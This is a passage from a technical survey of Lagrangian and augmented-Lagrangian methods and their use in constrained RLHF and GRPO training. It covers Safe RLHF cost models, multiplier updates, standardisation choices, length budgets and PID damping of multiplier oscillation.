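Every value of D is an upper bound on the best feasible reward, because the term −λ(x − 1) is never negative when x is feasible. The bound is 2, the unconstrained maximum, at λ = 0, and 1.625 at λ = 0.5. It is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals the constrained maximum of 1.5. The lowest bound always equals the constrained maximum in concave problems that satisfy the Slater condition, but it can be higher in other problems.

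The slope of D is λ − 1. Since x = 2 − λ, this is the same as −(x − 1), or minus the violation. Bertsekas (1975) points out that each inner optimisation therefore yields both the value of the dual function and its gradient. Once the algorithm has found the best x for the current λ, it can update λ without any further work:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(x − 1))

Here η is the step size, and the max is a projection that sets λ to zero if the step would make it negative. The method is called dual ascent because textbooks usually minimise the objective and so maximise the dual. Here the objective is a reward to maximise, so the same update is a descent step on D.

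Starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.5, the first four values of x are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and 1.125. The error in λ halves each round because the update multiplies it by 1 − η. A smaller η slows progress, and an η above 2 makes the error grow. With η = 9, the first update takes λ from 0 to 9, which sends x to −7. The next update would take λ to −63, so the projection resets it to 0 and the cycle repeats. The safe range for η depends on the curvature of D, which developers rarely know.

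Bertsekas (1976) adds two further weaknesses of dual ascent in a later survey, *Multiplier Methods*. It has to solve the inner problem many times because it converges only moderately fast, and it needs a problem with the right curvature, at least near the solution. Without that curvature, x may never settle, as happens with a linear reward when we maximise 2x subject to x ≤ 1, with x between 0 and 3. The Lagrangian is (2 − λ)x + λ, so the best x is 3 when λ is below 2 and 0 when λ is above 2, and every x is equally good at λ = 2. Dual ascent moves λ towards 2 while x jumps between 0 and 3, and only the average of x over many rounds approaches 1. In RLHF, the expected reward and cost are also linear, and the curvature comes from the KL term.

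Training a neural network to completion for every value of λ takes too much compute, so most constrained training takes one gradient step on the model and then one step on the multiplier. This is called a primal-dual update. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed weight is the special case with η = 0. Sohrabi and colleagues describe the multiplier as a running sum of past violations. It is therefore large after a long period of violation, and it stays large for a while once the constraint is satisfied. This lag causes oscillation, which they damp with a method from control theory.

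### The augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian method combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty. Birgin and Martínez (2007), in *Practical Augmented Lagrangian Methods*, explain it as a correction to where the penalty begins. With ρ = 9, the quadratic penalty left x at 1.1, which is 0.1 too high. Instead of raising ρ, the developer can start the penalty 0.1 earlier, at 0.9:

maximise 2x − x²/2 − (9/2) max(0, x − 0.9)²

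The slope is zero where 2 − x = 9(x − 0.9), which gives x = 1.01. Moving the penalty's starting point reduced the violation from 0.1 to 0.01 without changing the curvature.

If the shift is written as λ/ρ, the objective for any λ and ρ is

A(x, λ) = 2x − x²/2 − (ρ/2) max(0, x − 1 + λ/ρ)²

When the penalty is active, expanding the square gives λ(x − 1) + (ρ/2)(x − 1)² + λ²/(2ρ). The first term comes from the Lagrangian, the second is the quadratic penalty, and the third does not depend on x. The shift of 0.1 at ρ = 9 corresponds to λ = 0.9, the multiplier estimate that the penalty method had already produced.

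The update rule follows from the slopes. At the maximum of A, the slope of the reward equals λ + ρ(x − 1). At the true solution, it equals the true multiplier. Since the two points are close together, λ + ρ(x − 1) should be a better estimate of the multiplier than λ was. If the sum is negative, the shifted penalty is inactive and has no slope, so the estimate is zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + ρ(x − 1))

Nocedal and Wright derive the same rule from the game between x and λ. In the plain Lagrangian, λ can grow without limit as soon as x violates the constraint. They add a term, (λ′ − λ)²/(2ρ), that penalises moving from the old value λ to a new value λ′, so that λ′ minimises −λ′v + (λ′ − λ)²/(2ρ). The derivative with respect to λ′ is zero at λ′ = λ + ρv, and because λ′ cannot be negative, the update is λ′ = max(0, λ + ρv).

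In the example, solving the inner problem gives x − 1 = (1 − λ)/(1 + ρ). After the update, the error in λ is also (1 − λ)/(1 + ρ). Both errors therefore shrink by a factor of 1 + ρ each round, or tenfold at ρ = 9:

| Round | λ before | x | Violation | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 1.001 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

The quadratic penalty alone needs ρ = 999 to reduce the violation to 0.001, which means a curvature of 1,000 in the region above the limit. With the augmented Lagrangian, the curvature never exceeds 10.

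The penalty makes x less sensitive to λ, so the rule works here even though it looks like dual ascent with a step size of 9, which cycled on the same problem. Raising λ by 1 lowers x by 1 in the plain Lagrangian but by only 0.1 in the augmented one. Bertsekas interprets the update as a gradient step on the dual of the penalised problem, which is much flatter than the original dual.

The penalty also adds the curvature that the linear problem lacked. When maximising 2x subject to x ≤ 1 with ρ = 9, the first round gives x = 1.22 and raises λ to 2, and the second gives exactly x = 1. Bertsekas shows that one update is enough whenever the best achievable reward changes linearly with the threshold.

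Curved constraints behave similarly. Nocedal and Wright minimise x₁ + x₂ on a circle. The solution is (−1, −1). A quadratic penalty with a coefficient of 1 gives about (−1.1, −1.1). With the same coefficient and a multiplier estimate that is 20% too small, the augmented Lagrangian gives about (−1.02, −1.02).

Bertsekas compared the penalty method with the augmented Lagrangian method on a problem with two variables and one linear constraint. He started both with a penalty coefficient of 0.1 and doubled it each round. To get the solution to about four digits, the penalty method took 16 rounds, by which time its coefficient had reached almost 3,300. The augmented Lagrangian took seven rounds and ended with a coefficient of 6.4. When he multiplied the coefficient by eight each round instead, the penalty method took six rounds and the augmented Lagrangian took four. He calls the problem trivial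 but representative, and reports that in other computational studies the augmented Lagrangian saved roughly 30% to 80% of the computing time.

### Choosing the penalty coefficient

In the augmented Lagrangian method, a larger ρ means fewer rounds, but each round is harder to solve. Bertsekas recommends raising ρ by a constant factor not much greater than one and starting each round from the previous round's solution. He also describes a rule from Powell that raises ρ only if the constraint violation has not fallen by a set factor since the previous round. If there are several constraints, each can have its own coefficient, which rises only while that constraint is improving too slowly.

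LANCELOT, a widely used software package, changes ρ more abruptly. As Nocedal and Wright describe it, the program compares the constraint violation with a target in each round. If the violation meets the target, the program updates the multipliers and keeps ρ. Otherwise it keeps the multipliers and multiplies ρ by 100. Birgin and Martínez use a version of Powell's rule and also cap the multipliers at a fixed maximum. Their convergence proofs need the multipliers to stay bounded, and guaranteeing that without a cap requires much stronger assumptions about the problem.

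### Origins

Richard Courant was the first to propose the quadratic penalty, according to Nocedal and Wright. Sohrabi and colleagues trace simultaneous gradient steps on the variables and the multipliers to work by Kenneth Arrow and others in 1958. Magnus Hestenes and Michael Powell independently published the augmented Lagrangian in 1969, and it was at first called the method of multipliers.

Of the two, only Powell discussed convergence. Bertsekas writes that Powell predicted the method's advantage over ordinary penalties but did not prove that it converges with a bounded ρ. Other researchers proved this later. The original papers also did not cover inequality constraints such as x ≤ 1. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar covered them in the early 1970s, and in *Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Functions* he developed the matching duality theory for nonconvex problems. The textbook *Constrained Optimization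 and Lagrange Multiplier Methods* (Bertsekas, 1982) brought this work together.

### What the convergence theorems assume

The strongest guarantee for the quadratic penalty method assumes that the optimiser finds the exact global maximum in every round and that ρ grows without limit. Any point the solutions converge to is then a global solution of the constrained problem. Nocedal and Wright note that finding the global maximum every time is generally not possible. If each round only brings the gradient close to zero, the method may instead converge to a KKT point, or to an infeasible point where no small change reduces the violation.

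Theorems on the augmented Lagrangian near a solution assume that the reward and the cost have continuous second derivatives. They also assume that the gradients of the binding constraints are linearly independent, so that no constraint duplicates another, and that the Lagrangian curves downwards in every direction that stays within the constraints. If ρ is also above some minimum, and the starting λ is not too far from the true one for that ρ, the error in x is at most a constant times the error in λ, divided by ρ. The constant and the minimum are usually not known in advance.

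For concave problems with convex constraints, Bertsekas reports that λ approaches an optimal value from any non-negative starting point. The penalty coefficient does not have to be large, as long as it does not shrink to zero. Training a network's weights is not a concave problem, so only the local theorems and the general ones that follow could apply to it.

Birgin and Martínez show that the method can converge without concavity or derivatives. If the functions are continuous and each round ends within ε of the global maximum of its inner problem, any limit of the solutions is feasible and within ε of the best feasible value. The difficulty is then in finding that near-global maximum in each round. To show that ρ stays bounded, they again need second derivatives, along with inner solutions whose errors shrink faster than the violation.

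Several other proofs cover methods that stop solving each inner problem early. A separate paper by Bertsekas (1976) analyses stopping rules based on the size of the gradient. Conn, Gould and Toint (1991), in *A Globally Convergent Augmented Lagrangian Algorithm for Optimization with General Constraints*, prove convergence for a method with its own stopping rules for the inner problems and show that the penalty need not grow indefinitely. The theory still lacks a single framework. *Convergence analysis of primal-dual augmented Lagrangian methods and duality theory* (2024) notes that earlier attempts to unify the proofs covered only finite-dimensional problems with inequality constraints.

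Even when all the conditions hold, the augmented Lagrangian method usually converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor each round, as in the example. Interior-point methods based on second derivatives get faster as they approach the solution. Birgin and Martínez think this difference in speed explains why research on augmented Lagrangians declined after 2000, although it matters mainly when the user needs very high precision.

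The table lists the assumptions behind these methods. No theorem requires evaluation to take little compute, because the theorems describe behaviour over many rounds without counting the compute used in each one. The last assumption is also absent from the theorems, because in a classical problem the function to be maximised is the goal itself.

| Assumption | Where the methods rely on it | In the example |
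|---|---|---|
| Smooth functions | Gradients guide the inner optimiser, and the local theorems use second derivatives | The reward is a parabola and the cost a straight line |
| Exact values | Any error in the violation passes into λ, and squaring a noisy violation makes it too large on average | x − 1 has no error |
| Cheap evaluations | Each round solves a complete inner problem, which can take hundreds of evaluations | One line of arithmetic gives the reward |
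| Inner problems solved to a tolerance | The update treats x as the best response to the current λ, and the tolerance tightens over the rounds | A formula gives the best x exactly |
| Functions that mean the same wherever the optimiser goes | A higher r has to be a better outcome, and a lower cost a safer one, at every point the optimiser reaches | 2x − x²/2 is the goal at every x |

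## Running multiplier updates during reinforcement learning

Constrained reinforcement learning uses the primal-dual update, which alternates one step on the policy with one step on the multiplier λ. The policy is therefore never quite optimal for the current λ, and both steps rely on estimates from a small batch of responses.

Dai and colleagues believe that their 2023 method was the first to bring this kind of training to RLHF, and later methods keep most of its structure. One iteration runs as follows:

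1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each response.
3. The algorithm updates its estimate of the mean cost.
4. The multiplier λ rises if this estimate exceeds the threshold d and falls if it is below d.
5. The algorithm computes an advantage from the rewards, A_r, and another from the costs, A_c, and combines them into (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).
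6. PPO uses the combined advantage to take a step on the policy.

For example, one response to a request might be thorough but harmful, with A_r = 1.5 and A_c = 2, and another safe and fairly useful, with A_r = 0.5 and A_c = −1. At λ = 0.5 their combined advantages are 0.33 and 0.67, so training makes both more likely. At λ = 1 they are −0.25 and 0.75, so training makes the harmful response less likely. The harmful response's combined advantage is zero at λ = 0.75, where λA_c equals A_r.

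Liu and colleagues update λ after the policy step instead, which delays its effect by one iteration.

### The cost model

The multiplier needs a cost with a meaningful zero. For a pair of responses in which annotators ranked y₁ as more harmful than y₂, Dai and colleagues train the cost model on this loss:

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂))

Here s is +1 for a response that annotators labelled unsafe and −1 for one they labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. To justify the other two, Dai and colleagues imagine a response with a cost of 0, exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. Labelling a response unsafe then means ranking it as more harmful than this imaginary one, so the same formula covers both safety labels and comparisons between responses.

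Suppose both responses are unsafe and have costs of 3 and 1. The loss is 0.13 for the ranking and 0.36 for the two labels. If the model lowers both costs by 4, the ranking loss stays at 0.13 but the label loss rises to 4.36. The labels therefore determine where zero lies on the cost scale, which the ranking alone does not.

Dai and colleagues also tried using the raw output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost, without rankings, and harmlessness improved much less. The rankings appear to help because the policy can learn from them which of two unsafe responses is worse.

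The cost model scores only complete responses, so every token except the last has a cost of zero. PPO needs a second critic, besides the one for the reward, to spread this cost over the earlier tokens. The extra critic and the cost model make constrained training use noticeably more memory and compute than ordinary RLHF.

### Estimating the cost and moving λ

A single batch gives a rough estimate of the mean cost. If 10% of responses are harmful, the rate estimated from 32 independent responses has a standard error of about five percentage points, half the true rate. Dai and colleagues therefore use a moving average of the cost scores, which is less noisy but lags when the policy changes.

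They update the logarithm of λ rather than λ itself. With Ĉ for the moving average and α for the step size, the rule is

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĉ − d)

The extra λ on the right comes from the chain rule, since the derivative of λ(Ĉ − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(Ĉ − d). Updating ln λ keeps λ positive without a projection.

It also makes λ change more slowly when it is small, because each update changes it by roughly αλ²(Ĉ − d). With α = 0.01 and a mean cost that stays 2 above the threshold, λ needs about 450 updates to climb from 0.1 to 1, but only about 45 more to reach 10. If a long safe period pushes λ close to zero, training is therefore slow to respond when harm returns. Most later methods add a multiple of Ĉ − d directly to λ and keep the result between zero and a fixed cap.

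Averaging reduces noise in the measured rate but does not remove bias. *Safety as a Budget* (Han, 2026) analyses a scorer that overstates the true rate of some behaviour by b. The multiplier λ stops moving when the measured rate equals the limit d, so the true rate settles at d − b. If no policy can reach that rate, λ rises until it hits its cap. If the scorer understates the rate by enough, λ falls to zero and the constraint has no effect.

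Han ran into the first of these problems with a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model. The model had to keep harmful assistance and unnecessary refusals at or below 10% each, and each limit had its own multiplier. The scorer, a small open model that Han used without further training, overstated the refusal rate by 16 percentage points, so the measured rate would have exceeded the limit even if the model had never refused unnecessarily. The refusal multiplier rose to between 1.5 and 3.0 and discouraged refusals, even though a separate judge found hardly any unnecessary ones.

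After training with limits, 7.6% of responses to adversarial prompts were harmful, compared with 8.9% after training without them. Han then corrected the cost model's scores using a few hundred labelled responses, and the share fell to 4.8%. The cost model's errors can change as the policy learns to exploit them, and a correction made in advance may miss those changes.

### Combining reward, cost and drift

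Dividing by 1 + λ turns the combined advantage into a weighted average, with a weight of 1/(1 + λ) on the reward and λ/(1 + λ) on the cost. Without the division, a rise in λ would also make the whole policy update larger.

The division creates a problem for the KL penalty. If the penalty were part of the reward alone, a multiplier of 9 would cut it to a tenth of its intended size. Dai and colleagues instead subtract half of the penalty from the reward and add the other half to the cost. Writing k for log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), the combined score of a response is

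[(r − βk/2) − λ(C + βk/2)] / (1 + λ) = (r − λC) / (1 + λ) − βk/2

The penalty now has a constant weight of β/2, which is 0.05 at the paper's setting of β = 0.1, but its weight relative to the reward is (β/2)(1 + λ). This equals β when λ is 1 and 5β when λ is 9. Increasing λ to reduce harm therefore also strengthens the penalty for moving away from the reference model, relative to the reward, so the algorithm does not solve the problem in which β is fixed.

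The loss that Dai and colleagues print also has a flaw, because it clips the reward and cost terms separately with the same PPO formula. That formula limits changes that increase a term, which suits the reward, but training is meant to reduce the cost. The loss therefore places no limit on how far one batch can lower the probability of a costly response. Combining the two advantages before clipping, as in step 5, restores the limit.

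### What the Safe RLHF experiment established

In 2023, Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B that follows instructions, through three rounds. In each round they collected responses and human judgements, trained a new reward model and a new cost model, and ran the constrained training. Before the second and third rounds, they red-teamed the current model by attacking it with prompts designed to provoke harm, and added the successful kinds of attack to the training prompts.

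The share of harmful responses fell from 53% to 2.5%. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to expected win rates over Alpaca of about 89% and 80%.

The cost models misjudged the safety of about 15% of test responses in the last two rounds, and they agreed with the annotators only 74% to 76% of the time on which of two responses was more harmful. The policy still became much safer by the annotators' labels.

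It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the multiplier. Every round used new prompts, judgements and scoring models. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues also changed the threshold, the starting value of λ, its step size and the weight on an extra training loss on instruction data. Some evaluation prompts came from the same red-teaming as the training prompts, which probably favours the final model. A fixed-weight run on the same three rounds of data would have shown what the multiplier contributed, but Dai and colleagues report none.

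The comparison with seven fixed weights comes closer to isolating the effect of the adaptive weight, though the search over fixed weights was coarse. The experiment is good evidence that the whole procedure worked on a small model, but weaker evidence that the adaptive weight helped.

A successor, *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), extends the method to models that also take images. Han describes its cost model as trained on human preferences about multimodal responses.

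### How GRPO changes the multiplier

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. A constrained version can do this before or after it combines reward and cost, which determines whether λ weights cost against reward in standard deviations or in their original units.

Suppose the algorithm standardises the two scores separately. With r̄ and C̄ for the group's means, and σ_r and σ_c for its standard deviations, the advantage is

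A = (r − r̄)/σ_r − λ(C − C̄)/σ_c

Taking out the factor 1/σ_r gives

A = (1/σ_r) [(r − r̄) − λ(σ_r/σ_c)(C − C̄)]

The expression in square brackets is the usual combination of reward and cost, with λσ_r/σ_c in place of λ. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 2 and the costs have a standard deviation of 0.1, a multiplier of 1 acts as a multiplier of 20.

The method can still meet the threshold, because the update for λ compares the unstandardised mean cost with d. If every group had these standard deviations, λ would settle at a twentieth of its usual value. But in practice they vary from prompt to prompt. On a prompt where the costs have a standard deviation of 4 instead of 0.1, the same λ acts as 0.5. A trivial difference in harm on one prompt can then count as much as a serious difference on another, so the policy may meet the threshold without earning the highest reward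 that the threshold allows.

With a cost of 0 or 1, the scaling depends on how common violations are. In a group of eight responses, a violation's standardised cost is about 2.6 if it is the only one, 1 if there are four, and 0 if all eight are violations. A group made up entirely of violations raises λ but gives the policy no direction for improvement, as in any method that subtracts the group's mean. Han therefore trained only on harmful prompts for which the starting model had given both harmful and harmless responses. Of 598 candidate prompts, 130 qualified.

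Now suppose that the algorithm combines the scores first and divides by the standard deviation of the sum, σ_S:

A = [(r − r̄) − λ(C − C̄)] / σ_S

Dividing both parts by the same σ_S leaves the exchange rate between them at λ within a group. But σ_S depends on λ, by an amount that differs between groups, so raising λ also changes how much each prompt contributes to the update.

Han gives a case in which λ disappears from the update. On harmful prompts, the cost is the estimated probability p that the response gives harmful help, and the reward is 1 − p. The combined score is then 1 − (1 + λ)p. Its standard deviation also contains the factor 1 + λ, so standardising the score cancels it. A multiplier of 10 therefore produces exactly the same update on these prompts as a multiplier of 0, and harmful prompts lose the extra weight the multiplier was supposed to give them relative to harmless ones.

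Han compared four ways of scaling the advantage, using the corrected scorer and limits of 10% on harm and on refusals. The table gives the share of harmful responses to adversarial prompts in one training run of each kind:

| Scaling of the advantage | Multiplier on harmful prompts | Harmful, no limits | Harmful, with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, standardised within each group | Cancels | 8.0% | 10.6% |
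| Sum, standardised over the batch | Acts, but a larger λ shrinks the updates on harmless prompts | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Sum, not divided at all | Acts as λ | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| Reward and cost standardised separately | Acts as λσ_r/σ_c | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Repeated runs support the main contrast. When the sum was standardised in each group, the harm multiplier climbed to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet over three runs harm averaged 10.2% with limits and 8.9% without them. With limits, harm averaged 4.8% under separate standardisation and 6.1% when the sum was left undivided. The undivided version had a worse baseline of 13.1% without limits, so the limits removed more harm there. It also moved the policy about half as far from the reference model.

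### Constrained GRPO

Girgis and colleagues recommend separate standardisation and call their method Constrained GRPO. They also make the weights on the reward and costs sum to one. With a single constraint, this is the same as dividing by 1 + λ.

If the algorithm standardises the sum, the standardised reward has a weight of σ_r/σ_S and the standardised cost has a weight of λσ_c/σ_S. If the reward has a standard deviation of 2, the cost has one of 0.1, and λ is 1, the cost has a twentieth of the reward's weight. Girgis and colleagues regard this as a distortion, because λ no longer shows how much each component influences the update.

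That view is reasonable when the scales are arbitrary, as they are for many learned scores, but less convincing when a unit has a fixed meaning. For example, a developer who sets a penalty per token does not want that penalty to depend on how much the lengths in a group vary. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not preserve the original Lagrangian, and they justify it by its stability and results.

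They tested the two versions on three tasks. In a small grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while rarely stepping on lava or letting its battery run low, with limits of 1% on each. Standardising the sum drove both violation rates almost to zero early on and made learning less stable. Separate standardisation let the rates rise towards their limits, which allowed the agent to reach the goal more often.

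The second task used a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model to plan the path of a simulated car. Separate constraints limited collisions, leaving the drivable area and driving in the wrong direction to at most 1% of plans each. On difficult test scenes, the car stayed within the drivable area 92.8% of the time with separate standardisation and 88.7% with standardisation of the sum, compared with 78.9% before this training. Neither version reached the required 99%. PPO with a multiplier avoided collisions in 98.6% of scenes, compared with 95.7% for Constrained GRPO.

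On grade-school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set minimum levels for correctness and formatting. With separate standardisation, the 7-billion-parameter model got 88.7% of problems right, using 257 tokens on average. With the sum standardised instead, it used 120 tokens but got 73.1% right. PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1% at 328 tokens. Separate standardisation also raised the two smaller models' accuracy by five to seven percentage points. These results favour separate standardisation within GRPO but do not show that it beats a method with critics.

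*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same scaling to train robot policies. *AP-GRPO* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a model that reconstructs what patients with impaired speech meant to say. The model has to preserve about 95% of the clearly audible words in the recording. Zhang and colleagues treat the size of the learned multiplier as a sign of how difficult each disorder is. This interpretation needs caution, since a multiplier on standardised scores also depends on how widely the scores vary in each set of recordings.

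### Replacing the multiplier with its final value

In a concave problem with a single best answer, a developer could run the multiplier once and then use the value it settles at as a fixed weight. Han tried this with a commercial scorer and undivided advantages. Under a 10% limit on harm, λ rose to 2.0 and then settled at 1.42, and 7.6% of responses to the adversarial prompts were harmful. A fixed weight of 2 gave 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from 7.6%. A fixed weight of 1.42 gave 12.0%, about the same as training without a limit.

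The run lasted only 80 steps, so the policy had not converged, and the early period, when the multiplier was high, seems to have produced much of the result. Some weight therefore does reproduce the result, but it can't be read off the final multiplier. The weight of 2 also did not carry over to the open scorer, where it gave 9.7%, compared with 7.1% for the limit with corrected readings.

Lower limits gave fewer harmful responses, as intended, with rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% at limits of 20%, 10% and 5%. These figures come from single runs, and repeated runs varied a lot. In three runs with the 10% limit, the rate of harmful responses was 4.6, 5.7 and 0.2 percentage points lower than in training without the limit.

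### Limits on length

Response length makes a useful contrast, because its cost is exact. Liu and colleagues limit the average length L̄ to a budget of B tokens with the update

λ ← λ + η(L̄/B − 1)

and keep λ between zero and a ceiling. The natural cost for a response of L tokens would be L/B − 1, but with this cost any positive λ rewards a response for being shorter even when it is already well within the budget. When Liu and colleagues tried it, the model's responses collapsed early in training into extremely short and useless text.

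GRPO probably made the collapse worse. Liu and colleagues standardise the sum of reward and cost within each group. If a group's responses are all correct or all wrong, they differ only in length, and λ cancels as it did in Han's example. Even a tiny multiplier then pushes for shorter responses as strongly as a large one would.

Their solution is to penalise the policy only for tokens over the budget, with the cost max(L/B − 1, 0), while still updating the multiplier from the true average length. When every response in a group is within the budget, the cost doesn't push the policy towards shorter responses. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, this version got 48.3% of benchmark problems right using 2,119 tokens on average. The version with the unclipped cost eventually recovered from its collapse but did worse on both measures, with 47.4% and 3,281 tokens.

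The ceiling on λ keeps long correct answers from scoring below short wrong ones. A correct answer earns a reward of 1, so if its length L exceeds the budget B, it scores 1 − λ(L/B − 1) after the length penalty. If λ exceeds B/(L − B), this score is negative, which is lower than the 0 a short wrong answer receives. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, λ therefore has to stay below 1.

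Penalising only the excess slightly changes the problem being solved. Liu and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, this lowers the expected reward by at most B divided by the maximum length. At these settings the bound is 0.5, or 50 percentage points of accuracy, which guarantees very little. They describe the bound as conservative, and the measured loss was much smaller. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 51.1% to 50.3% correct on four mathematics benchmarks, while its average response shrank from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens. Ordinary GRPO without a limit gave 48.4% correct and an average response of 3,484 tokens.

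*Leash* (2025) also combines a multiplier with a penalty that applies only to excess length. On models with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, it cut the number of tokens by about 60% on average without losing accuracy, and training converged faster than with a constant penalty.

Measuring the cost exactly does not guarantee that the limit holds after training. In Liu and colleagues' result, the model used 2,462 tokens, which exceeds the budget of 2,000. The average stayed near the budget during training, but the training set had a different mix of problems, and responses were capped at 4,000 tokens, compared with 32,000 in the evaluation. The model used 1,556 tokens on a standard set of competition problems and 3,976 on the much harder AIME, an American olympiad qualifier.

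## Keeping the multiplier from oscillating

The multiplier λ may oscillate during training even when a program can measure the cost exactly, as it can with length. Because λ is a running total of past violations, it peaks just as the measured mean cost Ĉ falls to the threshold d.

Suppose the multiplier's step size η is 0.05, the right value of λ is 1.5, and the mean cost stays 2 above the threshold for the first 100 updates. Over those updates λ rises from 0 to 10. If the cost then drops to 0.5 below the threshold, λ falls by 0.025 per update and needs 340 updates to get back to 1.5. Meanwhile, the policy gives up reward for more safety than the developer asked for. The cost is still below the threshold when λ passes 1.5, so λ keeps falling, and eventually the cost rises above the threshold again.

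### Why the swings persist

A simple model of training near the solution shows how fast the swings die out. Let x be the policy's distance from the solution along one direction, and let ℓ be λ minus its correct value. The cost has slope b, so the violation is bx. The Lagrangian has curvature a, meaning that its slope falls by a for each unit of x. If both steps are small, the policy and the multiplier follow

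x′ = −ax − bℓ and ℓ′ = ηbx

where a prime marks a rate of change over time and η is now the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

x″ + ax′ + ηb²x = 0

A weight on a spring obeys the same equation, with a as the friction and ηb² as the stiffness. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) derives the version with many variables, building on work by Platt and Barr from the 1980s.

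The damping ratio, ζ = a / (2b√η), determines whether the policy oscillates. A policy that starts from rest returns to the solution without crossing it if ζ is 1 or more, and oscillates around it if ζ is below 1. With a = 0.2, b = 1 and η = 1, ζ is 0.1, and a policy that starts 1 unit over the limit swings to 0.73 under it, then back to 0.53 over it, and so on.

In RLHF the friction comes mainly from the KL penalty, so lowering β lowers a, and switching the penalty off removes most of the damping. With the ln λ update of Dai and colleagues, the effective step size grows with λ², so ζ falls in inverse proportion to λ, and a run that is stable at λ = 1 may oscillate at λ = 5.

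### Adding a proportional term

The standard remedy makes the weight on the cost depend on the current violation as well as on the total of past ones:

weight on the cost = λ + K_P(Ĉ − d)

Control engineers call the running total integral control and the new term proportional control. The constant K_P is the proportional gain. In the model, the new term adds K_P b² to the friction:

x″ + (a + K_P b²)x′ + ηb²x = 0

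With K_P = 1.8, the friction rises from 0.2 to 2 and the damping ratio from 0.1 to 1. Lowering η can also bring the ratio to 1, but then the return to the limit is very slow:

| Setting (a = 0.2, b = 1) | Damping ratio | First overshoot | Time until the error stays below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 1, no proportional term | 0.1 | 73% | about 45 |
| η = 0.01, no proportional term | 1 | none | about 66 |
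| η = 1, K_P = 1.8 | 1 | none | about 7 |

The quadratic part of an augmented Lagrangian supplies the same proportional term. If v is the violation, the slope of (ρ/2)v² is ρv times the slope of the cost, so the penalty adds ρv to the weight on the cost, and ρ plays the role of K_P. Both methods also bring in the curvature of the cost, multiplied by the violation, which can work against the damping. Stooke and colleagues see avoiding this curvature as an advantage of their rule over a quadratic penalty, but the λ in their equation already includes the proportional term, and writing it out produces the same curvature.

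*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) shows that the equivalence holds when training takes one gradient step on the policy per multiplier update. PPO usually takes several steps on each batch while holding the multiplier constant, so the match is only approximate. Outside the single-step case, the paper recommends the explicit augmented Lagrangian because proportional control may miss some local solutions.

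Extra friction also allows convergence to some solutions that a plain multiplier would never reach. In the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues, the Lagrangian has negative curvature at the correct solution, with a ≈ −1.15 and b² = 0.75. This makes the friction negative, so the oscillations grow. Any K_P above about 1.54 makes the friction positive, which explains why the example worked only with damping.

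### PID control

The full method of Stooke and colleagues adds a derivative term, which responds to how fast the cost is rising. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Estimate the mean cost Ĉ from a new batch and compute v = Ĉ − d.
2. Update the running total, I ← max(0, I + v).
3. Compute the rise in cost since the last batch, D = max(0, Ĉ − Ĉ_prev).
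4. Set λ ← max(0, K_P v + K_I I + K_D D).
5. Take the policy step with this λ.

Setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the ordinary update with step size K_I. The integral term is necessary because the proportional and derivative terms vanish once the cost settles at the threshold, where λ usually still needs to be positive.

If the limit on harmful responses is 10% and four successive readings are 20%, 16%, 12% and 9%, the ordinary update with K_I = 10 sets λ to 1.0, 1.6, 1.8 and 1.7. Adding a proportional term with K_P = 10 changes these to 2.0, 2.2, 2.0 and 1.6. With this term, λ starts higher and begins to fall at the third reading, while the constraint is still violated.

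The derivative term can raise λ before the cost reaches the threshold. It is zero when the cost is falling, so it never slows the decrease. The difference between two noisy readings is noisier than either reading, so Stooke and colleagues smooth the proportional and derivative terms.

All the gains have to grow with the scale of the reward, because making every reward ten times larger makes the correct λ ten times larger too. To avoid retuning, Stooke and colleagues multiply the cost gradient by the ratio of the two gradients' lengths, so that reward and cost have equal influence at λ = 1. With this change, training runs with rewards scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10 were almost identical. Standardising reward and cost separately in GRPO has a similar purpose.

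### Filtering the error

A proportional term passes noise straight into λ. If K_P is 10 and the measured rate of harm has a standard error of five percentage points, noise alone gives λ a standard deviation of 0.5. The method of Sohrabi and colleagues, νPI, therefore applies the proportional gain to a moving average of the violation, ξ:

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)v

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I v + K_P(ξ − ξ_prev))

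At ν = 0.9, the filter reduces that standard deviation to about 0.11 but delays the proportional response by roughly nine updates. If a whole swing takes only 20 updates, the correction arrives too late to damp it.

Sohrabi and colleagues recommend setting ξ to the first measured violation, so that the first step matches the ordinary update. They use ν = 0 when measurements are noise-free. They suggest fixing a fairly large K_P and then trying values of K_I around a step size that works without K_P. Damping increased steadily with K_P in their tests, so a developer can find K_P by bisection, raising it if the cost overshoots and lowering it if the run ends with the constraint violated.

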